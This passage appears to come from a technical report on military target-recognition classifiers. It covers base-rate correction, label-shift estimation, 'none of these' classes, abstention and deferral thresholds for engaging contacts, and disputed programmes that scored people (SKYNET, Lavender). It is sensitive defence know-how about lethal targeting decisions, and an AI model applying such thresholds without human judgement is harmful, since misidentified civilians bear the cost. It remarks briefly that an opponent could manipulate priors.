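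Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on three sets of medical data, using networks trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. In the test data, one class made up only 20% of the examples. Using the true priors raised accuracy from 67% to 78% for diabetes and from 68% to 79% for liver disorders, but only from 91% to 93% for breast cancer. The network could already separate the breast cancer cases well, and the prior makes little difference when the evidence is strong.

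### What an alarm means at different base rates

Suppose an air-defence classifier detects 95% of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. An alarm is then 47.5 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 tracks.

| Prior | Hostile tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
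| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 5 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

A contractor who tests a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile tracks can truthfully report that 98% of its alarms are correct. Near a busy airport in peacetime, where perhaps one track in 1,000 is hostile, only 4.5% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. During an attack in which one track in five is hostile, 92% would be correct, so a crew that learned in peacetime to dismiss alarms would be making a serious mistake if it kept doing so.

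An alarm that is correct 4.5% of the time still makes a hostile track about 45 times as probable as it was before the alarm. A second alarm from an independent sensor with the same error rates would raise the probability to 69%. This figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. A flock of birds that triggers a false alarm on one radar will probably trigger another when the same radar looks again.

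The prior can also vary by place and time. A track inside a civil air corridor may need a much lower prior than one low over the sea, but setting the prior by position is safe only if the classifier does not already use position. Suppose the ratio of hostile to harmless tracks is ten times as high outside the corridor as inside, and the training data reflected this. For a track outside the corridor, a classifier that uses position will already have multiplied the odds of a threat by ten. If an engineer then raises the prior odds by the same factor, the odds will be multiplied by 100 in total.

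### Estimating base rates from the classifier's own output

An armed force may have no reliable figure for the share of hostile tracks in a new area. Counting the classifier's labels gives an estimate, but this method has known biases when conditions change (*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, 2025). If one track in 1,000 is hostile, the classifier above raises an alarm on about 2.1% of tracks, so counting alarms would overestimate that share by a factor of about 21.

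One standard method removes this bias by using the known error rates. If $a$ is the share of tracks that raise an alarm, $d$ the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi'$ the unknown share of hostile tracks, then

$$a = d\,\pi' + f\,(1 - \pi') \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi' = \frac{a - f}{d - f}$$

With a true base rate of 1%, alarms make up 2.93% of tracks, and the formula gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 1%.

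For more than two classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, measure how often the classifier gives each label to each true class, then invert that matrix to convert the label counts in use into base rates. They prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grows, even if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that three conditions hold:

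- Each class produces the same readings in use as in training.
- Every class that occurs in use also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix has an inverse, which it lacks if the classifier cannot tell two of the classes apart.

The estimate is also unreliable when the matrix barely has an inverse. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the alarm count by five. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a soft version of the matrix that replaces each predicted label with the classifier's full set of probabilities, and Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar approach when the ordinary matrix has no inverse.

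The other standard method, which Saerens and colleagues introduced, is based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating unknown quantities by repeated correction. It works as follows:

1. Start with the training mix as the estimate of the base rates.
2. Use the prior correction to recompute the class probabilities of every new contact.
3. Average these probabilities over all the contacts. The averages are the new estimate of the base rates.
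4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on an even mix of hostile and harmless tracks gives 30 of 100 new tracks a 90% probability of being hostile and the other 70 a 10% probability. The average is 34%. Correcting to a prior of 34% lowers the two probabilities to 82% and 5%, and their average over all the tracks to 28%. Repeating the correction with each new average as the prior gives 26.4%, then 25.6%, and the estimate settles at 25%. This fits the data, because 90% of 25 hostile tracks and 10% of 75 harmless ones add up to the 30 tracks that the classifier scored at 90%. Counting the tracks above 50% would have given an estimate of 30%.

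In a test on artificial data with a true base rate of 10%, Saerens and colleagues got an average estimate of 14.7% from EM and 18.1% from the confusion matrix. The confusion matrix method's larger error is probably due in part to their measuring the matrix on the training data, where a network makes fewer errors than it will in use. Both estimates still improved accuracy, from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, compared with 94.0% using the true priors. When the base rates had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy very slightly, so Saerens and colleagues recommend a statistical test for a change before applying it.

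Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe these two methods as still dominant, and EM as the more accurate when the classifier is calibrated. In theory, EM needs every class probability to be right, not just the highest. Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the most confident labels, then works through the less confident contacts one at a time, updating the prior after each. It did better than EM on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The method assumes that confident labels are nearly always right, which is its weak point for a military sensor because networks can assign high confidence to kinds of object that were not in their training data.

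None of these tests covers base rates as low as those in peacetime air defence. Saerens and colleagues tested base rates no lower than 10%, and an error of five percentage points would make an estimate of 0.1% meaningless. Chance variation also makes such low rates hard to estimate. Among 10,000 tracks with ten hostile ones, the classifier in the table raises about 209 alarms. That number typically varies by about 14 either way, which is more than the number of alarms caused by hostile tracks. Knowing the classifier's error rates precisely is just as important. If the false-alarm rate is 2.1% rather than the assumed 2.0%, the estimated base rate doubles to 0.2%.

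Large changes in the share of hostile tracks are much easier to detect than small ones. If the share jumps from one in 1,000 to one in five, the expected number of alarms in 50 tracks rises from one to ten. But 50 tracks may be too many to wait for when missiles are already in the air, and an estimate from recent traffic always lags behind events. Intelligence about an imminent attack can justify a higher prior before the first hostile track appears. An opponent could also exploit an automatic estimate by flying harmless sorties for weeks to lower the prior before an attack.

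### When unfamiliar conditions distort the estimate

Both methods assume that each class looks the same in use as in training. Suppose the true base rate stays at 1%, but sea clutter absent from the training data doubles the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. The classifier now raises an alarm on 4.91% of tracks. An engineer who still uses 2% in the formula gets (0.0491 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 3.1%, about three times the true base rate.

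Using this estimate as the classifier's prior makes the error worse. In the new conditions, 19% of alarms are correct. An engineer who left the prior at 1% and kept using the old error rates would calculate 32%, which is already too high. Raising the prior to 3.1% would increase the calculated figure to 61%. The clutter therefore causes more false alarms and, through the raised prior, also makes each alarm look more credible to the crew.

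The relative distortion is smaller when threats are more common. With a true base rate of 20%, the same rise in false alarms changes the estimate only to 21.7%. A fall in false alarms can also distort the estimate. If the false alarm rate drops to 1% while the true base rate is 1%, the formula gives a slightly negative share of hostile tracks. A negative share is obviously wrong, whereas 3.1% looks plausible. Camouflage also lowers the estimate. If it cuts the detection rate from 95% to 50%, the formula gives about 0.5% instead of 1%.

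Lipton and colleagues imagine a clinic whose pneumonia classifier was trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. Months later, it labels 5% of patients positive. An epidemic could cause this, but so could a new X-ray machine. Their statistical test detects a change in base rates from a change in the mix of labels the classifier assigns, but it relies on each class still looking the same. If the classes look different, a new machine can trigger the same warning as an epidemic.

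Many airliners broadcast their identity, so an engineer in an air-defence unit can measure how often the classifier raises a false alarm on them under current conditions. If the rate has risen to 4%, putting 4% into the formula restores the estimate of 1%. However, clutter or small private aircraft may cause false alarms at a different rate. Checking a random sample of all recent contacts by hand is slower but covers those contacts too.

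Objects of a new class also contaminate the estimate. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that the error they add to the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM aims to find, depends only on their share of contacts, whatever they look like. A small share of such objects therefore cannot greatly distort an estimate of 20%. But if they make up 1% of contacts and missiles make up 0.1%, even a limited error could be larger than the true share of missiles.

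When no estimate of the prior is trustworthy, Saerens and colleagues mention choosing the rule that does best under the least favourable prior. In the earlier example with two bell curves two standard deviations apart, and with both kinds of error counting equally, that rule puts the criterion halfway between the curves and has a 16% error rate whatever the base rate. In peacetime, this protection against a wrong prior would produce some 1,600 false alarms in 10,000 tracks.

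### Giving "none of these" a probability

A classifier that has to divide all the probability among known classes applies its priors to unfamiliar objects too. Suppose a contact's reading has a likelihood of $10^{-6}$ under "fighter" and $10^{-8}$ under "missile". Neither class fits, as with the propeller-driven drone, but at equal priors Bayes' rule gives a 99% probability of "fighter".

If wartime intelligence raises the prior for "missile" to 99%, the result becomes about 50% for "fighter" and 50% for "missile". An operator might think the contact is equally likely to be either, when it is probably neither.

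Now add a class called "none of these", with a prior of 1% and a likelihood of $10^{-4}$, and divide the other 99% equally between the two known classes. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives:

| Class | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 49.5% | $10^{-6}$ | $4.95 \times 10^{-7}$ | 33% |
| Missile | 49.5% | $10^{-8}$ | $4.95 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.3% |
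| None of these | 1% | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 67% |

"None of these" is now the most probable answer, although its prior was only 1%. With the wartime split of 99 to 1 in favour of "missile", it would get 98%.

The result depends heavily on the $10^{-4}$, which is how often objects other than fighters and missiles would produce this reading. The classifier cannot estimate this likelihood because it was trained only on fighters and missiles. The estimate has to come from an assumption about what unknown objects look like, or from data that includes some of them.

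An engineer could make the assumption explicit. Suppose the reading records speed, height and strength of echo, and the engineer divides the possible combinations into 10,000 cells. If an unknown object is equally likely to fall in any cell, each has a likelihood of $10^{-4}$. This method is easy to explain but partly arbitrary. If the engineer allows for a wider range of speeds and heights, giving 100,000 cells of the same size, the likelihood drops to $10^{-5}$ and the posterior for "none of these" falls from 67% to 17%. A tenfold cut in its prior would have the same effect. Engineers should try several values and tell operators if the answer depends on the choice.

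Measured or simulated examples of birds, drones, balloons and foreign aircraft give a better-founded likelihood, but only for objects like the examples. A broad "none of these" class also does not help against a good decoy. If a decoy's reading has a likelihood of 1% under "missile", the $10^{-4}$ under "none of these" is 100 times lower, and "missile" gets a probability of more than 99.9%. Decoys need their own class, with a likelihood based on whatever small differences from a missile the sensor can measure.

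The remaining source is unlabelled data from the place of use. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) formally defines *open set label shift*, in which the shares of known classes may change and a new class may appear, but each known class must look the same as in training. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes PULSE, a method for this setting that learns directly to separate known from new classes and so avoids an arbitrary threshold on an uncertainty score. In experiments, it did better than methods that use such a threshold. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) also aims to estimate the new class's share, and that estimate could replace the assumed 1%.

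These methods need extra assumptions. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that the share of unknown objects cannot in general be worked out from the data without prior knowledge. Suppose 10% of contacts give readings typical of a fighter. They might all be fighters, or half might be an unknown aircraft with identical readings, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these cases. The methods also require known classes to keep looking the same, so after the first snowfall they may count snow-covered tanks as a new class.

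### Expectations learned from context

Correcting the prior removes an expectation that applies equally to every reading. A network can also learn expectations that depend on the rest of the image. The MSTAR networks, for example, associated patches of grass with particular vehicles. Changing the class mix does not remove these associations, because the network uses the background as evidence of the vehicle's class.

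Vision-language models give a clear example. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models to count things in familiar pictures, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo or the legs of a puma. The models got every question about the original pictures right. When the researchers altered the pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe or a fifth leg, average accuracy across seven kinds of task fell to 17%, and 76% of answers matched the usual version instead of the altered picture. On animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

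Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of the models' image-processing parts, and it answered the leg question correctly 95% of the time. The features therefore contained information about the change that the models' answers did not reflect. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image made little difference, and the newer models GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved similarly.

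A pattern within the picture can have the same effect as general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then altered one cell and asked models about it. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A classifier might make a similar error when one vehicle in a long column of trucks is a missile launcher, though the study did not test this.

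Some of the pictures were hard for other reasons, such as small logos on cars or large numbers of rows to count, and people under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test with 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts and with the altered parts clearly visible. People chose the right answer for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and the models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures.

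High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below two smaller models with public weights. The models wrongly gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. If this carries over to military images, a model might report a gun or a missile that is no longer on its vehicle.

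A strong expectation can be rational. Five-legged pumas hardly exist, so anyone shown a blurred photograph of a puma should answer that it has four legs. The models' fault is that they also follow the expectation when the picture is clear. Telling them that some images had been altered was, in effect, an instruction to change the prior, but it raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%. People did equally well with or without the warning. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points, so reasoning evidently does not solve the problem.

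The two studies differ on how much the background contributes. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing or changing the background. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained only 4.3 points. However, the parts left visible often still revealed the subject. For example, a feathered leg suggests a bird. Either way, developers of defence systems can borrow the method by making pairs of images that differ in one important detail, such as a launcher with and without its missiles, and checking whether the answer changes. The same pairs can test human crews, who also have strong expectations.

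### Two programmes that scored people

Base rates matter most when a system searches a large population for a few cases. Two reported programmes searched for people in this way, using intelligence data instead of military sensor readings. There is serious dispute about what each one did.

In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about SKYNET, a programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. According to the slides, the false-alarm rate was 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers, and an improved version lowered it to 0.008%. Among 55 million people, a rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false flags. If there were 1,000 couriers, the programme would flag 500 of them, so about one flag in 200 would be correct. The improved version would produce about 4,400 false flags, and about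 one flag in ten would be correct. The slides mention only seven known couriers, which is far too few to measure a miss rate precisely.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest score in the slides. He had interviewed al-Qaeda leaders and denied belonging to the group. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have phone records like a courier's. Such a reporter is neither a courier nor a random phone user, but a system that has learned only to separate those two groups may choose "courier" because it is the closer match.

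In a 2016 article for Ars Technica, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued that the programme might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the slides contained no evidence that SKYNET selected anyone for a strike. A flag would have been very weak evidence against any individual, but analysts could still reasonably start from a list on which one name in ten is correct. The arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, because the number of wrongful deaths, if any, depends on what happened after people were flagged, which is not in the slides.

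Lavender is an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, it marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was right in about 90% of several hundred cases checked. They said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

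In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) side partly with the military. In a footnote citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, they say the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds are likely incorrect, and they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. They treat the wider controversy as outside their study, so the footnote is not an independent investigation.

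Unlike SKYNET's 0.18%, the reported 90% already includes the base rate, because it is the share of marked people whom the checkers considered correctly marked. Applying Bayes' rule to it would therefore be a mistake. Taken at face value, it implies that about 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The figure holds only for the threshold and population in the sample. If commanders lowered the threshold and added 10,000 names, only half of them correct, the overall figure would fall to 81%, which would overstate the accuracy for the added names. The figure also depends on the checkers' records, since an outdated file could make a wrong match look correct.

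## Deciding when the classifier should decline to answer

Even with a well-chosen prior, a classifier will sometimes give a contact a 60% probability of being a threat. If it has to pick a label, the crew may act on one that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The classifier can instead abstain, which means giving no label and passing the case on. Abstention takes time and attention, so the developer needs a rule for when it is worthwhile.

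### Deriving the rule from costs

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rule for rejecting cases. The classifier abstains if the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from abstaining. If every wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$, the classifier abstains whenever its highest posterior probability is at most $1 - c$ (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023). With $c = 0.1$, it answers only when that probability is above 90%.

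A threat classifier's errors are not equally bad. Suppose that engaging a civilian costs 1,000, missing a threat costs 100 and asking an operator, who always answers correctly, costs 5. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If $p$ is the probability of a threat, the expected costs are:

- $1000\,(1 - p)$ for answering "threat"
- $100\,p$ for answering "non-threat"
- $5$ for asking

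Answering "non-threat" has a lower expected loss than asking when $100p < 5$, which means $p$ is below 5%. Answering "threat" has a lower expected loss than asking when $1000(1-p) < 5$, which means $p$ is above 99.5%. The system should therefore ask when $p$ is between 5% and 99.5%.

The band applies to the posterior, so a wrong prior can put a contact inside the band when it belongs outside, or the reverse. The air-defence alarm in the earlier example meant a 4.5% probability of a hostile track in peacetime and 92% during an attack. Under these costs, the system should dismiss that alarm in peacetime and refer it to an operator during an attack.

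Operators make mistakes, which raises the expected loss from asking them. If they miss 10% of threats and mistake 2% of civilians for threats, the expected loss from asking is $5 + 10p + 20(1-p)$, and the band shrinks to between about 23% and 98.5%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the classifier's posterior probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

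Commanders may be unwilling or unable to put numbers on these costs. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) describes the costs of confusing hostile targets with friendly ones as potentially high but difficult to quantify. In his Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) avoids stating these costs by searching for the thresholds that catch the most targets within set limits on errors and rejections.

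But any pair of thresholds implies how bad engaging a civilian is relative to missing a threat. This ratio is the lower threshold divided by one minus the upper one. Thresholds of 5% and 99.5% imply that engaging a civilian is 10 times as bad as missing a threat, while 20% and 99% imply that it is 20 times as bad. A commander who disagrees with the implied ratio should reject the thresholds.

### When time is short

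Asking becomes more expensive when the operator is busy or the contact is close. With the other two costs unchanged and an operator who is always right, the band narrows as follows:

| Cost of asking | The system asks when the probability of a threat is |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 99.5% |
| 20 | 20% to 98% |
| 50 | 50% to 95% |
| 80 | 80% to 92% |
| 91 or more | Never: it answers "threat" above 90.9% and "non-threat" below |

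Most of the change is at the lower end. When the penalty for asking is 50, the system dismisses a contact with a 49% chance of being a threat. This follows from the assumption that engaging a civilian is ten times as bad as missing a threat. That ratio may be reasonable for a patrol drone but is much less so for a warship defending itself against missiles.

### Why unfamiliar inputs need a separate rule

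The cost rule works for ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred image that could show a tank or a truck. It fails for unfamiliar ones because it relies on a probability that the classifier has no basis for. If the classifier gives a combine harvester a 99.9% probability of being a tank, the rule treats it as a clear case. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls abstaining on ambiguous inputs "ambiguity rejection" and abstaining on unfamiliar ones "novelty rejection". Military researchers have long made the same distinction. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, used one model for "non-declarations" and another for "out-of-library" targets.

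In principle, a single calculation of expected loss could cover both. Suppose the classifier gives a contact a 99.9% probability of being a threat, so engaging it has an expected loss of 1 if it belongs to a known class. Suppose also that half of unfamiliar objects are civilian, so engaging one has an expected loss of 500. If there is a 2% chance that the contact is unfamiliar, the expected loss from engaging it is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 500$, or about 11. That is more than the loss of 5 from asking, so the system should ask. The same would be true if the chance were 1%.

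Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best possible rule has this form, weighing the expected cost of an error on familiar data against the likelihood ratio between familiar and unfamiliar data. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn the rule from familiar data alone. A developer without a trustworthy figure for that 2% can instead let the OOD detector override the cost rule, so that a flagged contact never gets an automatic label, however probable that label seems.

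The override also refers many objects that the classifier labelled correctly. In the earlier example with 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, referring all 575 at a penalty of 5 each gives a total of 2,875, or about 36 for each unfamiliar object caught. That penalty is small if acting on a wrong label could kill civilians. If unfamiliar objects were ten times rarer, it would be about 317 for each one caught. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) likewise reports that the relative performance of methods changes with the share of unfamiliar inputs and the penalty for accepting them.

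*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tests a radar classifier that can reject images, in work involving the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The classifier was trained to identify ten vehicles. Three others appeared in training only as examples to reject, and the remaining unlisted vehicles appeared only in the tests. The networks learned to produce large feature values for the ten listed vehicles and small ones for everything else, and the system rejected any image whose values were too small. All training sets contained simulated images, and some also had up to 250 measured ones.

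| Networks | Measured training images | Accuracy on listed vehicles, no rejection | AUROC for unlisted vehicles | Accuracy on all vehicles, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 43.2% | 0.823 | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 35.2% | 0.797 | 31.6% |
| 1 | 250 | 86.2% | 0.912 | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 92.2% | 0.952 | 74.0% |

The last column counts rejecting an unlisted vehicle as correct. A buyer who saw only the 92.2% and the AUROC of 0.952 would expect a much better system than one that handles 74% of vehicles correctly. In many of the errors, the system accepted an unlisted vehicle and assigned it to one of two listed classes. Averaging 25 networks helped when the networks had some measured images, but made the system worse when they had none.

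The threshold in this experiment maximised the share of unlisted vehicles rejected minus the share of listed vehicles rejected. If 1% of vehicles in use are unlisted, choosing the threshold this way amounts to assuming that accepting an unlisted vehicle is 99 times as bad as rejecting a listed one.

### What to do with a flagged contact

If there is time, the most useful response is to use another sensor. In *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm*, Thompson (2006) tested this approach on measured radar data and found that combining the decisions of several sensors worked significantly better than a single look, though simulations had slightly overestimated the results. A second look takes time and may require a second aircraft, and switching on a radar can reveal its position. Laine's experiments suggest that recognition may improve when the correlation between radar sensors is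 lower.

Reporting a coarser label takes almost no extra time but gives the crew less information. If a vehicle has a 40% probability of being a T-72, 35% of being a T-62, 20% of being a BMP-2 and 5% of being a truck, the system can report "tracked armoured vehicle" with 95% confidence. This is often enough to decide where to send a patrol. A coarser label is a poor response to an OOD flag, however, because the 95% comes from the same untrustworthy probabilities, and the vehicle could be something else with tracks, such as a bulldozer.

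Referring the contact to an operator brings in knowledge that the classifier lacks, such as flight plans or the positions of friendly units. But it takes up the operator's attention, and the operator may have only the same blurred image to look at.

Holding fire protects a misidentified civilian and keeps the other options open, but while it lasts it carries the same loss as answering "non-threat". That loss is small for a parked vehicle under observation, but in missile defence holding fire can be the most dangerous choice. Suppose a contact is heading for a warship, and the loss is 10,000 if a missile hits and 1,000 if the ship fires at a harmless contact. Firing at once always stops a missile, while asking an operator takes ten seconds and lowers the chance of stopping one by 20 percentage points. If $p$ is the probability that the contact is a missile, the expected loss from asking is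 $5 + 2000p$, where 5 is the fixed loss from asking. The system should hold fire only if $p$ is below 0.06%, ask the operator if it is between 0.06% and 33%, and fire without asking if it is higher.

If there is no time to ask, firing has a lower expected loss than holding fire whenever the probability that the contact is a missile is above 9.1%. For a flagged contact, the crew can't take that probability from the classifier, but it may have a rough idea of how many flagged contacts on such a course have been missiles. If the share is more than one in eleven, a standing order to hold fire on every flag is a mistake under these losses. If the contact could be a full airliner, and shooting one down counts as a loss of 100,000, the break-even probability rises to 91%.

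A ship can also fall back on hand-written rules like those of Phalanx, which check whether a contact will hit the ship, whatever the contact is. The crew has to choose between these responses before an attack, since ten seconds is too short to debate them.

### Accuracy against the share of cases answered

Selective classification describes abstention without assigning it a penalty. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier might be wrong on 10% of 1,000 contacts if it answers all of them, 3% if it answers the 800 it is most confident about, and 1% if it answers only the top 500. A developer can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which suits a unit with a limited number of operators, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy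 for each.

The accuracy gained by declining to answer depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In the radar experiments by Rainey and colleagues, holding back the 32% of measured images that the detector flagged raised network D's accuracy near the training angle from 87% to 92%. With a perfect ranking, holding back only the 13% that were classified wrongly would have raised it to 100%.

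*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes how Geifman and El-Yaniv added a guarantee in 2017. Their method uses the highest softmax probability as the confidence score and sets the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate on answered cases stays below a chosen limit. Such a guarantee requires a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 answered test cases, even if the classifier gets all of them right.

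The limit also applies to the error rate averaged over all answers. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, a classifier that always answers "non-threat" has an error rate of 0.1% and meets a 1% limit while missing every threat. A buyer should therefore ask for separate limits on missed threats and false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured the effect of breaking this assumption, using artificial data and a set of cancer images in which the test images came from a different hospital system. As the covariate shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking, and the classifier no longer picked out the easy cases to answer. Dividing the logits by a constant made the stated confidence more accurate but did not close the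 gap, which is expected with two classes because the division leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier theory that a guarantee covering every possible distribution shift requires either an assumption about the shift or a classifier that can sometimes decline to answer. One line of work lets the system reject the whole test distribution instead of individual cases. In military use, such a classifier would report, after its first flights over a new area, that it is unfit for use there.

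### Sets of possible classes

Instead of declining to answer, a classifier can return every class that remains plausible. Conformal prediction makes these sets in much the same way as conformal p-values set a detector's threshold:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true class.
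3. For sets that contain the true class 90% of the time, take the 90th smallest score as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new contact, include every class whose score is at most 0.85, which means every class with a probability of at least 15%.

A contact with probabilities of 60% for "tank", 30% for "truck" and 10% for "bus" gets the prediction set {tank, truck}. A contact with 84%, 11% and 4% gets {tank}. If every class in a set is hostile, the crew may not need to know which is right, but a set that mixes tanks and buses is a reason to ask which is right. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, built such sets for radar target recognition with only a small amount of measured data.

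The 90% is an average over all contacts, so it may not hold for those given a single class. Suppose half the contacts get a set containing every class, which is always right, and the other half get a single class, which is right 80% of the time. The sets contain the true class 90% of the time overall, but an operator who sees a single class should be only 80% confident in it.

If an object's class is not on the classifier's list, no prediction set can contain the true class, and the classifier may still confidently return {tank}. Covariate shift also breaks the coverage guarantee, which holds only while the set-aside examples and the new contacts are exchangeable, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) explains.

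*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction sets on a search-and-rescue robot (the "SAR" of the title), with thresholds set on simulated images and then applied to real ones. The five-class terrain classifier was right on 58% of the real image patches. The standard method returned all five classes for every patch, so its sets always contained the right answer but were useless. The researchers attribute this to the classifier rather than to the change from simulated to real images. The classifier put nearly 100% of the probability on one class so often that the scores could hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

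An adaptive method did better. It makes its sets larger after one misses the true class and slightly smaller after one includes it. With a target of 95%, its sets included the true class 95.7% of the time but contained an average of 4.2 of the five classes. With a target of 80%, they averaged 2.5 classes. The method must be given the true class soon after each prediction, which is far easier for a robot in a test arena than for a crew that may never find out what it saw.

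### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for asking a person assumes that the person is equally helpful on every case. Learned deferral drops this assumption by training a model to predict which cases a particular expert will handle better than the classifier. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem and describes a penalty for each expert that can vary from case to case.

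Suppose any error carries a penalty of 100 and asking the operator carries a penalty of 5. If the classifier is 90% likely to be right and the operator 99%, the expected penalty is 10 if the classifier decides and 6 if it defers, so it should defer. On a cluttered radar image, the classifier might be only 70% likely to be right and the operator 60%. The expected penalty is then 30 if the classifier decides and 45 if it defers, so it should decide, even though it is much less likely to be right than in the first case.

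*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested the idea on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with three groups of human labellers as the experts. Each consultation carried a penalty equal to 5% of the penalty for an error. The system sent photographs to the more suitable experts and achieved higher accuracy and a lower total penalty than the comparison method. The test used everyday photographs, and the researchers had added errors to the human labels.

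People's reliability also changes during a shift at work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) points out that most methods assume reliability is fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases alter it. The paper's system predicts how reliable each expert will be next from their recent record of right and wrong answers. It did better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. A military version would have the same difficulty as the adaptive prediction sets, because a crew's recent record is available only if someone quickly establishes whether its answers were right.

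Learned deferral also needs the operators' own answers on the training images, in every condition that matters. The published Maven figures would not be enough to decide who should label a snow-covered tank, because they give the software's accuracy in snow but not the soldiers'. The model has no data on how well either the classifier or the operator labels a new class of object, so an OOD flag has to override learned deferral too.

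### Signs of a badly set threshold

A queue forms when the system refers contacts faster than operators can review them. If an operator can review 30 contacts an hour and the system refers 40, then 30 are waiting after three hours and each new one waits an hour. By then the cost of a referral is far above the 5 used to justify it. The system can raise the referral cost in its calculations as the queue grows, which narrows the band of probabilities it refers, or it can put the most valuable referrals first. For example, with the original costs, a contact with a 50% probability of being a threat has an expected cost of 50 if nobody reviews it, compared with 6 for a contact at 6%.

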